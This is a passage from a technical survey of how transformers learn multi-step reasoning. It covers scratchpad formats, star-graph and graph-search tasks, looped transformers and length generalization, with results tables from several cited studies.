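The network used one pass for each hop. In the first pass, it recalled the bridge entity by layer 3 at the last token of the question, and the remaining layers only carried it to the output. In the second pass, the network combined the written bridge entity, now the last token, with the second relation to recall the answer. It no longer depended on the starting entity or the first relation. For facts that training had never combined, the bridge entity appeared at layer 5 instead of layer 3, but the second pass worked the same way.

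The team points out that a network trained only on answers also takes until layer 5 to find the bridge entity, and suggests that finding it by layer 3 leaves more layers for the second hop. This can't be the main benefit, since the second hop starts again at the first layer of a new pass, and a two-layer network also learned the task. The benefit more likely arises because both hops can use one stored copy of the facts, as Johnston and colleagues' measurements suggested. The network must still use each fact in a new order, with the relation before the entity, which it apparently learned from its training questions.

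Another advantage of using the same weights for every step is that examples of any one step help train all of them. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses this to bound how much worse a model does on new problems than on its training data. Part of that bound grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

Yao, Ren and colleagues also put errors into the training questions by replacing correct entities with random ones. The table shows a two-layer network's accuracy on new questions of the kind seen in training, then on questions built from the facts that were never combined in training.

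| Share of training questions with errors | Only the answer is wrong | Bridge entity and answer are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.0% / 97.8% | 55.4% / 53.7% |
| 20% | 95.1% / 77.6% | 11.5% / 8.4% |
| 40% | 86.6% / 49.1% | 2.1% / 0.3% |

The team concludes that training on written steps tolerates some errors, mostly in the last step. When the bridge entity was wrong too, errors in one question out of twenty cut accuracy almost in half. A wrong bridge entity damages both hops because it teaches the wrong first recall and gives the second the wrong starting point.

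### Taking the steps away

If the answer depends on the written steps, replacing them should lower accuracy, and He and colleagues prove when it must. They let the model write its steps, replace them with text that doesn't depend on them, such as dots or a restatement of the question, and make the model answer. The model now answers in a single pass over the new text, so its accuracy can't exceed the task's *ceiling*, the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach. Any accuracy above the ceiling with the original steps therefore came from their content, however the model was trained.

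One experiment tested four-layer transformers on products of rearrangements from the group A₅, where a random guess is right one time in sixty, or 1.7%. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ (in a slightly stronger sense than usual), 1.7% is also the ceiling on long products for fixed-depth transformers that don't write down intermediate results. Transformers that wrote the running result after each rearrangement were right every time, for products of 8 to 128 rearrangements. When dots, random tokens or a template replaced the written results, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

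Other networks were trained to work without writing down the running result, which was instead given to them at every position as a training signal. These networks kept track of about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. A single pass can therefore do several steps in a row, up to a limit.

Some of the failures came from training rather than the limit. Networks that learned to write only some of the running results, so that each written step covered two or more rearrangements, stayed at chance, even though four layers are enough to track thirty rearrangements in one pass. On another group, where 100% accuracy is possible, networks without written steps reached only 25%.

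A drop in accuracy after erasing the written steps shows that the model relied on them, but it doesn't prove that the task requires them. Qwen3-32B, a pretrained reasoning model, solved 62% of A₅ problems with four rearrangements when it could reason in writing, and at most 3% when dots replaced its reasoning. It did just as badly without its reasoning on a group where the product amounts to adding numbers, which a network of fixed depth can do. Showing that any model would need the steps requires a known limit on what a model can compute without them and a long enough problem, since a large enough network could store the answers to all short ones.

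Cutting the steps short measures something else. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B kept only the first part of its reasoning and then had to answer:

| Share of the reasoning kept | Correct answers | Problems where the kept part already states the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The two columns rise together, so the test mostly measures when the answer first appears in the text. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because one pass can still find the sentence with the answer and copy it. Shuffling the tokens hurt accuracy as much as erasing them.

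A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. If a problem takes more steps in a row than one pass can perform, the model has to write intermediate results into the text, but the theorems would still hold if it wrote them in a code that no reader could follow. For a chain of two or three hops, the model may have found the answer internally and written steps that played no part in it, and a reader can't tell from the text alone whether it did.

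## When the written steps are themselves hard to learn

A model trained to write down its intermediate values may still fail to learn them. It predicts each written token in one pass through its layers, so written steps help only if each token follows from a few earlier tokens. A scratchpad can split a chain into steps and still leave one token as hard to predict as the original answer.

### How much one token asks for

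The steps written out in the previous section for the program a = 5, b = a + 3, c = b give only the finished values, b = 8 and c = 8, so the first 8 takes two lookups and a sum in one token. A longer format copies the equation first, then fills in the values, then computes:

```
b = a + 3 = 5 + 3 = 8
c = b = 8
```

The table shows which tokens the model must bring together in each format.

| Format | Token to write | Tokens it depends on |
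|---|---|---|
| Finished values only | 8 | the b just written; b, a and 3 on b's line; a and 5 on a's line |
| Equation first | a | the b just written; b and a on b's line |
| | 5 | the a just written; a and 5 on a's line |
| | 8 | the 5 and the 3 just written |

The short format needs six tokens at once, and the long one needs at most three. Altabaa and colleagues tried a similar pair of formats, one more detailed than the other, on their arithmetic problems.

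*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) measured how the level of detail in a scratchpad affects learning ordinary addition. A transformer trained without a scratchpad took about 60,000 iterations to learn the task. With a scratchpad that split the numbers by place value and then gave the sum at once, it took 10,000. With one that also wrote the total for each place, as in 100(21) + 10(10) + 1(19), it took 1,000. Longer scratchpads contain more tokens per example, so comparing iterations overstates their advantage somewhat, but probably not by a factor of ten.

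### Counting the tokens a learner must see together

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), proposed a measure of how hard a prediction is to begin learning. The *globality degree* is the smallest number of input tokens that a learner must look at together before it can predict the target any better than by guessing. The learner also gets the histogram, a count of how often each token occurs in the input. For an input *X* of *n* tokens and a target *Y*, the globality degree is the size of the smallest set of positions *S* for which

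$$I(X_S, \hat{P}_X;\; Y) \ge n^{-c}$$

for some constant *c*. Here $X_S$ is the tokens at those positions, $\hat{P}_X$ is the histogram, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The threshold is low. A faint hint is enough, even one that fades as the input grows, provided it fades no faster than some power of *n*.

Their main example is the *cycle task*. The input lists the links of a graph with 2*n* nodes, which form either one ring or two separate rings of equal size, and the model has to decide whether two given nodes are on the same ring. The depth argument of Sanford and colleagues rests on the same problem. With *n* = 3, the links might be a→x, x→q, q→a, b→y, y→t and t→b, and the model might have to decide whether a and t are on the same ring. Two links aren't enough to tell the two kinds of graph apart, because 6 of the 15 pairs of links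 join end to end in both. Three links can be enough, because they may close a ring. In general, any *n* − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least *n*.

The team trained GPT-2-style networks with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on 512 new graphs per training step. The number of training steps needed grew roughly exponentially with *n*, and the smallest network had not learned rings of seven nodes after 100,000 steps, or about 51 million graphs. On random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 links, a transformer passed 80% within about 2,000 steps. It seems to have relied on shortcuts such as counting the links at each node, which the cycle task rules out.

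Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer, starting from random weights, can efficiently learn to beat guessing exactly when the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove that it fails on a version of the cycle task, where the degree is not constant. The proof assumes attention without a causal mask, but most language models use one. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) raises this limitation. It also notes that the parity of all the bits in an input counts as easy under this measure, because the histogram already gives the number of 1s, which differs from the 2025 paper's own predictions.

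The same count works for written steps if we treat everything written so far as part of the input. Sparse parity with *k* secret bits has a globality degree of *k*, and writing the running results lowers it to 2. Both formats for b = a + 3 have a constant globality degree because neither needs more tokens as the program gets longer. The measure can therefore identify steps that get harder as problems grow, but it can't explain the tenfold difference between the two addition scratchpads.

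### Scratchpads for the cycle task

An *agnostic scratchpad* gives the model room to write but no guidance on what to write. Abbe and colleagues extend their proof to this case, so extra tokens alone don't help a model that learns only from final answers. This is compatible with the success of reinforcement learning on chains in the previous section, where the training data included short problems that a model could begin to learn from final answers alone.

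An *educated scratchpad* supplies the intermediate steps during training. For the cycle task, the model started at one of the two nodes and wrote each node it reached. In the example above, it writes a, x, q, a and then 0 for "not connected", because it has returned to the start without meeting t. Each new node has a globality degree of 3, because a learner that looks at only the current node and the two ends of one link will sometimes find that the link starts at the current node, which is enough of a hint. With this scratchpad, the networks learned the task easily as *n* grew.

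But they had not learned a method that works for rings of every size. The team trained a network on 24-node graphs in which the search always took 6 steps, then tested it on 24-node graphs that needed 12. It quickly reached perfect accuracy on the training problems but failed on the longer searches.

An *inductive scratchpad* contains the same steps, but the model uses only the question and the latest state to write the next one. The method hides earlier states from attention and renumbers the positions, so the network gets the same form of input at step 12 as at step 2. A network trained this way on 6 steps also solved problems that needed 12. On parity, training on up to 30 bits generalized to 50 or 55. On addition, one version generalized from 10 digits to 18, and another from 4 to 26 but with a less natural input format. These gains depend on someone deciding in advance what the model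 needs to remember from one step to the next. In the cycle task, this is only the current node and the question.

### When the correct steps give the answer away

A scratchpad can also fail because of how training presents it. Suppose a program contains two chains:

```
m = 7
k = 2
p = m
j = k
v = p
w = j
what is w?
```

A scratchpad with only the relevant lines, in the order the program runs them, would be k = 2, j = 2, w = 2. Once the model has written k, it can find the next name by looking for a line that refers to k. But to choose k rather than m as the first token, it has to trace the whole chain from w back through j to k without writing anything.

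Most language models learn by *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts each token of a training example from the correct tokens before it. When it learns to write j, the correct k is already written. So almost every token in the scratchpad trains the model to follow one link from the name just written, and only the first token trains it to trace the chain.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, isolated this problem in the *star-graph task*. Several arms of equal length run outward from a start node. The prompt lists all the links in random order and names the start and a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from start to goal. A model that follows links backward from the goal never has to choose between links, because each node has only one leading into it.

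Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small GPT-style transformers from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. All of them perfectly fit training sets of up to 200,000 examples. On new graphs of the same shape, they did about as well as picking an arm at random, finding the right path about half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. When given a randomly chosen first node, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

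The first node is hard to learn for much the same reason as sparse parity. Suppose the goal is three links from the first node, and the network could do ten different things at each link, only one of which is "find the node before this one". That makes 1,000 combinations. A network that gets one link wrong ends up at an unrelated node, so its first token is no better than a guess, and training gives no signal that the other two links were right. The network could have learned each link separately from the later nodes of the path, but the cheat has already made those nodes easy to predict.

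Two changes supported this explanation. When the models wrote the path backward from the goal, even those trained from scratch learned the task. In a *teacherless* version, the team replaced the earlier answer tokens with uninformative ones, so the models couldn't use the cheat. That worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs the models couldn't fit the training data. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that these results are consistent with the benefits of chain of thought, because the path back from the goal is itself a chain of thought, and the model has to output the first node without first writing that path.

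### Is the cheat the real obstacle?

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the cheat is not the main difficulty. The paper calls the problem *supervision adulteration*, meaning that training provides so much of the answer that the remaining tokens teach the wrong skill. Frydenlund trained small 8-layer transformers on up to 100 million newly generated graphs. On the unmodified task, no run succeeded, even on graphs of nine nodes. The models predicted the first node at chance and, in all but one run, the next two perfectly.

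Several small changes made the task learnable. The table gives the share of runs (usually out of five) that got more than 95% of paths right on graphs with three arms. Arm lengths include the start node.

| Change to the training | 5 nodes | 7 nodes | 9 nodes | 12 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| List each arm's links in order | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Hide or replace some earlier answer nodes | 80% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
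| Also rank all the upcoming nodes in order | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Add side branches to the arms | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Put the goal anywhere along the arm | 100% | 80% | not tested | not tested |
| Mix arms of different lengths, up to this one | 100% | 20% | 20% | not tested |

Frydenlund argues that most of these changes break the backward search into smaller ones. If the earlier nodes are hidden, the model can learn to predict the node just before the goal by following one link back, then the node before that by following two. Putting the goal close to the start has a similar effect, since the first node is then only one link away. This resembles the curriculum that helped Yao and colleagues' networks learn four hops. Moving the goal still lets the model cheat on every node after the first, yet the models learned the task, so removing the cheat can't be essential. Listing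 the links in order helps for a different reason. Otherwise, a model with a causal mask needs separate methods for links that appear before and after the one they connect to.

None of the changes kept working as the graphs grew. Even the most successful one, ranking the upcoming nodes, failed in all five runs with three arms of 15 nodes, although every run did better than chance. Results also depend heavily on the setup. Putting the goal anywhere along the arm worked in 16 of 20 runs, but in only 3 of 20 when Frydenlund went back to a fixed training set, a larger pool of node names, and a question placed after the graph. A negative result from a few runs of this task is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn it.

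The scratchpads in the same study separate the difficulty of choosing a path from that of following one. In one format, the model first listed the first and last node of every arm, sorted by the number of either the first or the last node. It then just had to look up the goal in this list. Only 4 of 80 runs succeeded, all on graphs with two arms. The models learned which nodes belonged in the list and how to sort them, but they couldn't match a first node to the last node of its own arm. This match requires no choice of path, but it takes several hops in one token, which the models also had trouble with when they had no scratchpad.

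In another format, the model wrote the nodes of the correct arm in any order before writing the path. It could have worked backward from the goal, finding each node with a single lookup, but it never learned to do so. Every run with arms of five nodes succeeded, but no run with four or five arms of nine nodes did. When Frydenlund trained the models to write the arm in reverse, every run succeeded.

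Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found further evidence that the cheat is only part of the problem. They trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once, but the models still answered one token at a time. On star graphs with two arms of five nodes, accuracy under ordinary training stayed at 50% however much data the models received. Training them to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples. On trees that branch at every node, where the previous node no longer determines the next, ordinary training began to work, but predicting several tokens was still better in most settings.

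They trace the benefit to a cleaner training signal. On a small star graph with one node between the start and the goal, the extra prediction is the goal. Learning to predict it trains the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then find the node that links to it. The extra token supervises the result of the first lookup, as the intermediate values did when Cheng and colleagues trained their two-stage models.

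On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%. On Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that even models predicting four tokens at once failed on star graphs with five arms of length five. Only the model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens scored 100%, in line with Frydenlund's results for ranking.

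Bachmann and Nagarajan suggested, but didn't test, that the same failure might affect complex tasks such as writing stories, where an author has to plan the backstory before writing a conflict that appears earlier in the story. Frydenlund's results make this less likely, because ordinary text varies in length and structure, and a little such variety was enough to make small star graphs learnable. The narrower finding that carries over to variable binding is that a scratchpad should not begin with a token that depends on the whole chain.

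### Following a chain and choosing a path

A variable chain is easy to follow starting from the question, because each name has one definition. A model that writes w = j, j = k, k = 2 always has exactly one possible next step. Supplying the correct answers to all previous steps during training does no harm here, because the skill the model needs is finding the next line. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) analyzes this kind of training on chains of variables.

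Many problems have no such direction. In a graph where nodes have several links in and out, a model may choose a link that leads nowhere and have to go back. *Depth-first search*, the standard method, follows links to new nodes until it reaches a dead end, then returns to the most recent node with an unexplored link. Suppose the links are s→p, s→q, p→r and q→t, and the goal is t. After visiting s, p and r, the search reaches a dead end, and the next new node is q. To write q, the model has to check that r and p have no links to unvisited nodes and that s still has one. So the choice of q depends on the whole list of visited nodes, even though the path from s to t is only two links long.

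In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) first tested whether small transformers could choose the next node on a path without writing any steps. The transformers learned to do this on graphs of up to 41 nodes when the training data ruled out shortcuts and covered short and long searches equally. In the trained networks, each node's position stored the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets, much as in pointer doubling. But when they trained 8-layer networks on larger graphs with the same number of examples (236 million), the share of runs that learned the task fell toward zero. Making the networks larger didn't consistently help.

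Written steps removed the need for more layers, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. In one version, the model received a graph and the nodes that a depth-first search had visited so far, and predicted the next one. Three layers were enough to learn every graph size the team tried. On graphs of up to 35 nodes, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation in total.

The other version, *selection-inference*, splits each step in two. The model first selects a visited node that still has an unvisited neighbor, then names that neighbor. Saparov and colleagues again found that four-layer models had more difficulty as graphs grew, and that larger models did no better on graphs of up to 45 nodes. To select a node, the model must still compare the links with the whole list of visited nodes, so this format may leave the hard part in a single step. The networks were small and their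 training was limited, and the researchers leave open whether much larger models or a curriculum would do better.

In theory, two layers are enough for every step of a depth-first search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves this with a construction whose first layer copies the name of the node where each link starts to the position of the node where it ends, the carrying described earlier. The second layer then finds an unvisited neighbor or the way back. A layer's size is defined as the product of its number of heads, its width and its numerical precision. For graphs with *N* nodes and many links, one layer needs a size of order *N*², while two layers need only about *N* log *N* each. For 100 nodes, leaving out constant factors, these sizes are 10,000 and roughly 660. The size must grow with the graph because the model has to keep track of which nodes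 it has visited.

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that a two-layer model can learn the method through gradient training and apply it to new graphs. Their proof uses a simplified model and training data designed for the purpose, so it does not contradict the trouble Saparov and colleagues had.

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small transformer can learn to search even when its only reward comes from reaching the goal. The model explores a hidden tree in which every branching node has the same number of children. At each step, it finds out which node it is on and whether that node is a dead end, then moves down to a child or up to the parent. One attention head looks up which children the model has already tried at the current node, and another detects dead ends and sends the model back up. After training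 on trees one level deep and then two levels deep, the model succeeds on deeper trees.

The format of the moves makes this search easier than the one Saparov and colleagues studied. Their model had to output the next new node in a single token, however far back in the search the unexplored link was. Yang and colleagues' model backs up one level per move and checks at each level whether any children remain, so it never has to search the whole history in one move.

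## When the chain is longer than any in training

A model can learn to write every step correctly at the lengths it trained on and still fail on slightly longer problems. Success on problems longer than any in training is called *length generalization*. Following forty links requires no more knowledge than following eight, so a model that manages only eight has not learned the general method.

An early test of this used variable assignment itself. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, gave Google's LaMDA models short Python programs whose variables are all true or false. Many lines overwrite an earlier value, and the model has to give the final value of one variable. In the scratchpad version, it copies out the program and notes each new value in a comment:

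```
k = True       # k = True
l = False      # l = False
k = k and l    # k = False
k = not k      # k = True
print(k)
```

### Fine-tuning against worked examples

The team fine-tuned models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters on programs of 3 to 8 operations, then tested them on programs of up to 19. When the models answered directly, they were nearly perfect at the training lengths, but accuracy dropped quickly on longer programs, and larger models did no better. As a control, the team trained other models on programs with shuffled lines, so that these models couldn't learn to run a program. On the long programs, they did about as well as the models trained on intact programs, so whatever the latter had learned about running a program didn't help them past the training lengths.

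The team's second task was parity, as in the earlier sparse-parity puzzle, except that every bit counts. The scratchpad gives the running parity after each bit. For prompting, the team rephrased the task as a coin-flip story like the one Wei and colleagues used. The table compares the methods on problems longer than those in training or in the prompt.

| Method | Parity | Variable assignment |
|---|---|---|
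| Fine-tuning on answers | fails | fails |
| Fine-tuning on scratchpads | fails | fails |
| Worked scratchpads in the prompt, no fine-tuning | well above chance at 20 flips | weak |
| Fine-tuning with worked scratchpads in each prompt | better than the prompt alone | no clear gain over fine-tuning on scratchpads |

Given a prompt with short worked examples, the largest LaMDA could write a correct 20-step scratchpad for the coin task. Anil and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning preserves length generalization when the model can already do the task from a prompt, as with coin flips. When fine-tuning has to teach the skill, as with variable assignment, they suggest that the model learns a version tied to the training lengths. In support of this, fine-tuning on the coin task also failed at longer lengths when it used an artificial prompt style that the pretrained model handled badly.

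To find out why fine-tuning on scratchpads failed, the team padded the parity problems so that every example had the same length and the bit needed next was always the same distance away. This helped, but the models still made mistakes, even in the first few steps, when the input was longer than in training. When the team hid every token that the current step didn't need, the models generalized perfectly. Irrelevant input bits did more harm than earlier running results. The models had learned to update the result, so the remaining problem was that they could not reliably find the next bit in a longer input.

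In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues reported the same pattern in a much larger model, GPT-3. They fine-tuned it on scratchpads for multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. The model was nearly perfect on the kinds of problems it had trained on but failed completely on those that needed longer or wider calculations. On multiplication, they kept training for 30,000 steps, far past the point where accuracy leveled off, and saw no improvement on the larger problems.

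### Reliable at 32 variables, lost past 40

Altabaa and colleagues developed the looped transformer described earlier in a more systematic study of the same failure. They trained models on arithmetic problems with up to 32 variables and tested them on problems with up to 128. A problem counted as solved only if the model got the value of every variable right.

Models that answered directly failed on all but small problems, even within the training range. Models trained on a chain of thought were nearly perfect up to 32 variables and fairly accurate at about 40, but their accuracy fell rapidly beyond that. Altabaa and colleagues searched over the number of layers, the width and the method of encoding token positions, and report the best model of each kind.

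They tried two scratchpad formats, both of which work through the variables in order. As in the pair compared in the previous section, one gives only finished values and the other starts from the equation:

```
x101 = 4
x101 = x23 + x91 = 22 + 5 = 4
```

In the full example in the paper's appendix, lines such as x22 = x23 + x3 = 10 show only part of the working. They copy the equation but leave out the values of x23 and x3, so the model has to look up 8 and 2 and add them in one token.

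Some models copied all the equations correctly on larger problems and still got values wrong. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that arithmetic is a common source of error. But a model can also get a value wrong by looking up the wrong number for a variable such as x23, and checking the equations doesn't distinguish this from an addition error.

### Four changes that reach 128 variables

Their alternative keeps the intermediate values inside the network. It has four parts.

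The model repeats its block of layers more times on longer chains, which need more passes but no new operation. In the earlier example, the first pass reads the variables that the input gives as numbers, such as x7 and x42. The second computes x23 from them, and the third computes x101 from x23 and x91.

Training also checks the model's internal vectors after every pass. If $E_i^{(t)}$ is the vector at variable *i* after pass *t*, and *W* is a linear map from vectors to scores for the 23 possible values, the training loss is

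$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i:\ \mathrm{depth}(i) \le t} \ell\big(W E_i^{(t)},\ \mathrm{value}(i)\big)$$

Here ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction. The condition under the second sum means that the loss after pass *t* includes every variable at most *t* levels deep and no others.

Next, the model rounds its vectors between passes. Each position holds four items: the kind of token, the variable's name, the operation and the value. After each pass, the model picks the most likely option for each item and builds a new vector from the four choices. A variable's value starts as "empty", and a later pass fills it in. Without rounding, small errors add up from pass to pass until the vectors are unlike any the block was trained on, which is called *drift*. Writing a token in a chain of thought has the same effect as rounding, so drift can't explain why the chain-of-thought models failed.

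During training, the researchers randomly replace some of the stored values with wrong ones so that the model learns to detect and correct them.

| Model | Result as problems grow |
|---|---|
| Ordinary layers, trained on answers | fails beyond small problems |
| Repeated block, trained on answers | slightly better |
| Chain of thought | nearly perfect to 32 variables, fades past about 40 |
| Repeated block, checked after every pass | better than chain of thought, declines slowly |
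| The same, with rounding | much better on large problems |
| The same, with error correction | nearly perfect at every size up to 128 |

The largest qualitative gain comes from combining repeated passes with a check on each one, since repetition alone barely helped. The case for error correction is less clear. It made no significant difference with two layers per block and worked only with four, and the best model with error correction is also deeper and wider than the best one without it. The two-layer model whose mechanism the team analyzed solved 99.98% of the larger problems without error correction, although the team had picked it as the best of several training runs.

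The method also relies on a lot of outside help. The training data has to include every intermediate value and its depth, the researchers chose the four items to suit this task, and the number of passes follows a preset rule. Other looped transformers, such as those of Jin and colleagues, have had far less such help.

### Compounding errors, and why they are not enough

Each step in a chain of thought builds on the last, so one mistake usually makes the later steps wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets *n* steps in a row right with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% accuracy per step, it gets 50 steps right about 60% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 95%.

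Dziri and colleagues found that wrong values in the models' written calculations more often came from a correct operation on a wrong earlier value than from a mistake in the operation itself. They also prove a limit that allows for recovery. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a calculation that has gone wrong returns to the right value with probability at most *c*. As the chain grows, the chance of being right at the end can't stay above

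$$\frac{c}{c + \varepsilon}$$

An ordinary chain of thought recovers from a mistake only by luck, so *c* and the limit are both close to zero. Training on corrupted values may help by raising *c*. If ε is 1% and the model repairs nine out of ten mistakes at the next step, accuracy settles at about 99% however long the chain is. The limit assumes a fixed error rate, so models that make fewer mistakes per step could still handle long chains.

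If the error rate per step stayed constant, accuracy would fall much more slowly than Altabaa and colleagues saw. A model that solves 99% of 32-variable problems gets about 99.97% of the variables right, and at that rate it would still solve 96% of 128-variable problems. The chain-of-thought models lost most of their accuracy soon after 40 variables, so they must have made more mistakes per step on larger problems. Anil and colleagues observed this directly on parity. The error rate per step jumped on inputs longer than those in training for models fine-tuned on scratchpads, but it stayed roughly constant for a LaMDA model fine-tuned with worked examples in each prompt.

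### Lookups that depend on position

A step gets harder in a longer problem partly because the lookup may depend on distance. Attention by itself ignores word order, so most transformers add a *position encoding*, which lets attention weights depend on where tokens are. The common rotary encoding makes the weights depend on how far apart two tokens are.

In the parity scratchpad, the distance back to the next bit the model needs equals the length of the row, so the model looks back 12 tokens for a 12-bit row and 30 tokens for a 30-bit row. A model trained on rows of up to 20 bits has never had to look back 30 tokens.

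Variable names offer a way around this, because a lookup can match on the name at any distance. The looped model of Altabaa and colleagues uses distance only within an equation, to collect the variable names, and then finds their values by name. Position encoding still mattered a great deal. In the looped models, an encoding of relative distance worked best by far. For the chain-of-thought models, Altabaa and colleagues say in one part of their paper that the rotary encoding was best and in another that using no encoding was.

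Longer problems also dilute attention. Suppose the attention score of the right line is 6 higher than that of every other line. With 10 other lines, the softmax gives the right one 98% of the attention. With 1,000 others, it gets only 29%, and the model copies a mixture that comes mostly from the wrong lines. Training on short problems does little to widen the gap, because a gap of 6 is already enough for them.

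### Few tokens, with matching positions

If irrelevant tokens make length generalization hard, it should be easier when each new token depends on only a few others. Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove a version of this for an idealized attention layer that scores groups of *k* tokens at once. The layer generalizes to longer inputs if *k* doesn't grow with the input and the relevant tokens always lie within a fixed distance of one another. This condition resembles the constant globality degree of the previous section, but it concerns generalization to longer inputs rather than whether learning can begin.

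Chains rarely meet the condition on distance, since a variable's definition can be anywhere in the program. *Position coupling*, which other researchers introduced in 2024, gets around this by giving related tokens the same position number. To reverse the word "cat", a model reads c, a, t and a separator, then writes t, a, c. Coupling numbers these tokens 1, 2, 3, 0, 3, 2, 1, so each output letter has the same number as the letter it copies, however long the word is.

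In variable assignment, the position that matters next depends on the program, so numbering the tokens in advance would require solving part of the problem. Golowich and colleagues therefore train the model to predict, along with each token, a position number that in effect marks where to look next. With these predicted positions and a scratchpad, the model followed chains of two to five hops in inputs up to three times as long as those in training. Removing either the predicted positions or the scratchpad made the results much worse.

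These tests used longer inputs but no chains with more hops than in training. The model learned to find the right lines among more irrelevant ones, which is the skill that Anil and colleagues found missing.

In their parity experiments, the team varied whether the scratchpad gave the running result after every one, two, three or four bits. All four versions were nearly perfect at the training lengths. The model that wrote a result after every bit generalized furthest, even though it had up to four times as many results to get right. In this task, combining fewer tokens at each step mattered more than taking fewer steps.

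Golowich and colleagues also trained a model on 64-token passages of ordinary text and tested it on passages of 128, adjusting the position numbers in training so that it could use the longer context. Five well-chosen tokens from the first half improved its prediction of the last token about as much as the whole first half did. Predictions in ordinary text may therefore also depend on only a few distant tokens, although the passages were short and the team picked the five tokens by their effect on the prediction.

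### Copying the whole state at every step

A scratchpad can also keep everything the next step needs close at hand. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, took the idea from the Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. In a *Turing Program*, each line of the scratchpad is a copy of the previous line with a small change. Adding 2718 and 356 looks like this:

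```
2718+356
271i+35g(1,4)
27b+3f(0,74)
2h+d(1,074)
c+^(0,3074)
3074
```

Letters mark the digits the model is adding. In the second line, i stands for 8 and g for 6. The parentheses hold the carry and the result so far, and the next line drops the digits the model has finished with. The mark ^ means a number has run out of digits.

Copying also has to work at new lengths, so the team used a position encoding in which some attention heads attend only to the last few tokens and the others use no position information. A transformer with 150 million parameters, trained from scratch on numbers of up to 50 digits, added 100-digit numbers correctly 98% of the time. Such a sum takes about 15,000 tokens, so the model made roughly one mistake per million tokens.

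It multiplied 100-digit numbers by one-digit and three-digit numbers with about 97% accuracy after training on up to 50 digits. On a task that requires adjusting two numbers to fit a list of data points, training on up to 50 points gave over 95% accuracy on 80 points.

In the addition tests, the model could attend to only the latest 500 tokens, about the last two or three lines of a long sum. This hid most of the old scratchpad, much as in the inductive scratchpads of Abbe and colleagues. Hiding earlier lines removes distractors, but it works only because every line repeats everything that later lines need. For a program with many variables, the same format would have to copy out all their values after each line, as in the traces of Nye and colleagues.

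Hou and colleagues also trained models on randomly generated Turing machines. The models predicted the next state almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long as in training, but were tested on only one step at a time, so errors could not build up. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results worsen just beyond the training lengths and that the scratchpads may be too long to be practical. Accuracy on long sums also varied considerably between training runs.

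### A proof that training can find the general method

These experiments leave open whether ordinary gradient training can find a solution that works at any length, or only one that works slightly beyond the training lengths. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* gives a partial answer for chains of variables. The prompt gives the value of x₀ and lines such as x₁ = g₁(x₀) and x₂ = g₂(x₁), where each *g* is an action that turns one value into another. The model then writes the value of each variable in turn. To write the value of x₂, it has to find the value of x₁ it just wrote and the line x₂ = g₂(x₁), then apply g₂.

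The model has a single layer, no position encoding, and one vector for each whole line. Training starts with one-step problems, which contain only the two lines that matter, so the feed-forward part can learn the actions while attention stays evenly spread. The researchers then freeze the feed-forward part and train attention on two-step problems. The variable's name appears in both lines that attention has to find, and this provides the training signal that teaches attention to search by name.

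The length of chain that a model can solve depends on the actions. Suppose each action adds a fixed number and takes a remainder, so that exactly one action leads from any value to any other. A model trained only on one-step and two-step problems then solves chains of up to about $d^{c}$ steps, where *d* is the size of the vocabulary and *c* is some constant between 0 and 1. The proof bounds the attention that goes to the wrong lines. If the wrong lines receive a thousandth of the attention in a two-step problem, it takes on the order of a thousand lines for them to outweigh the right ones.

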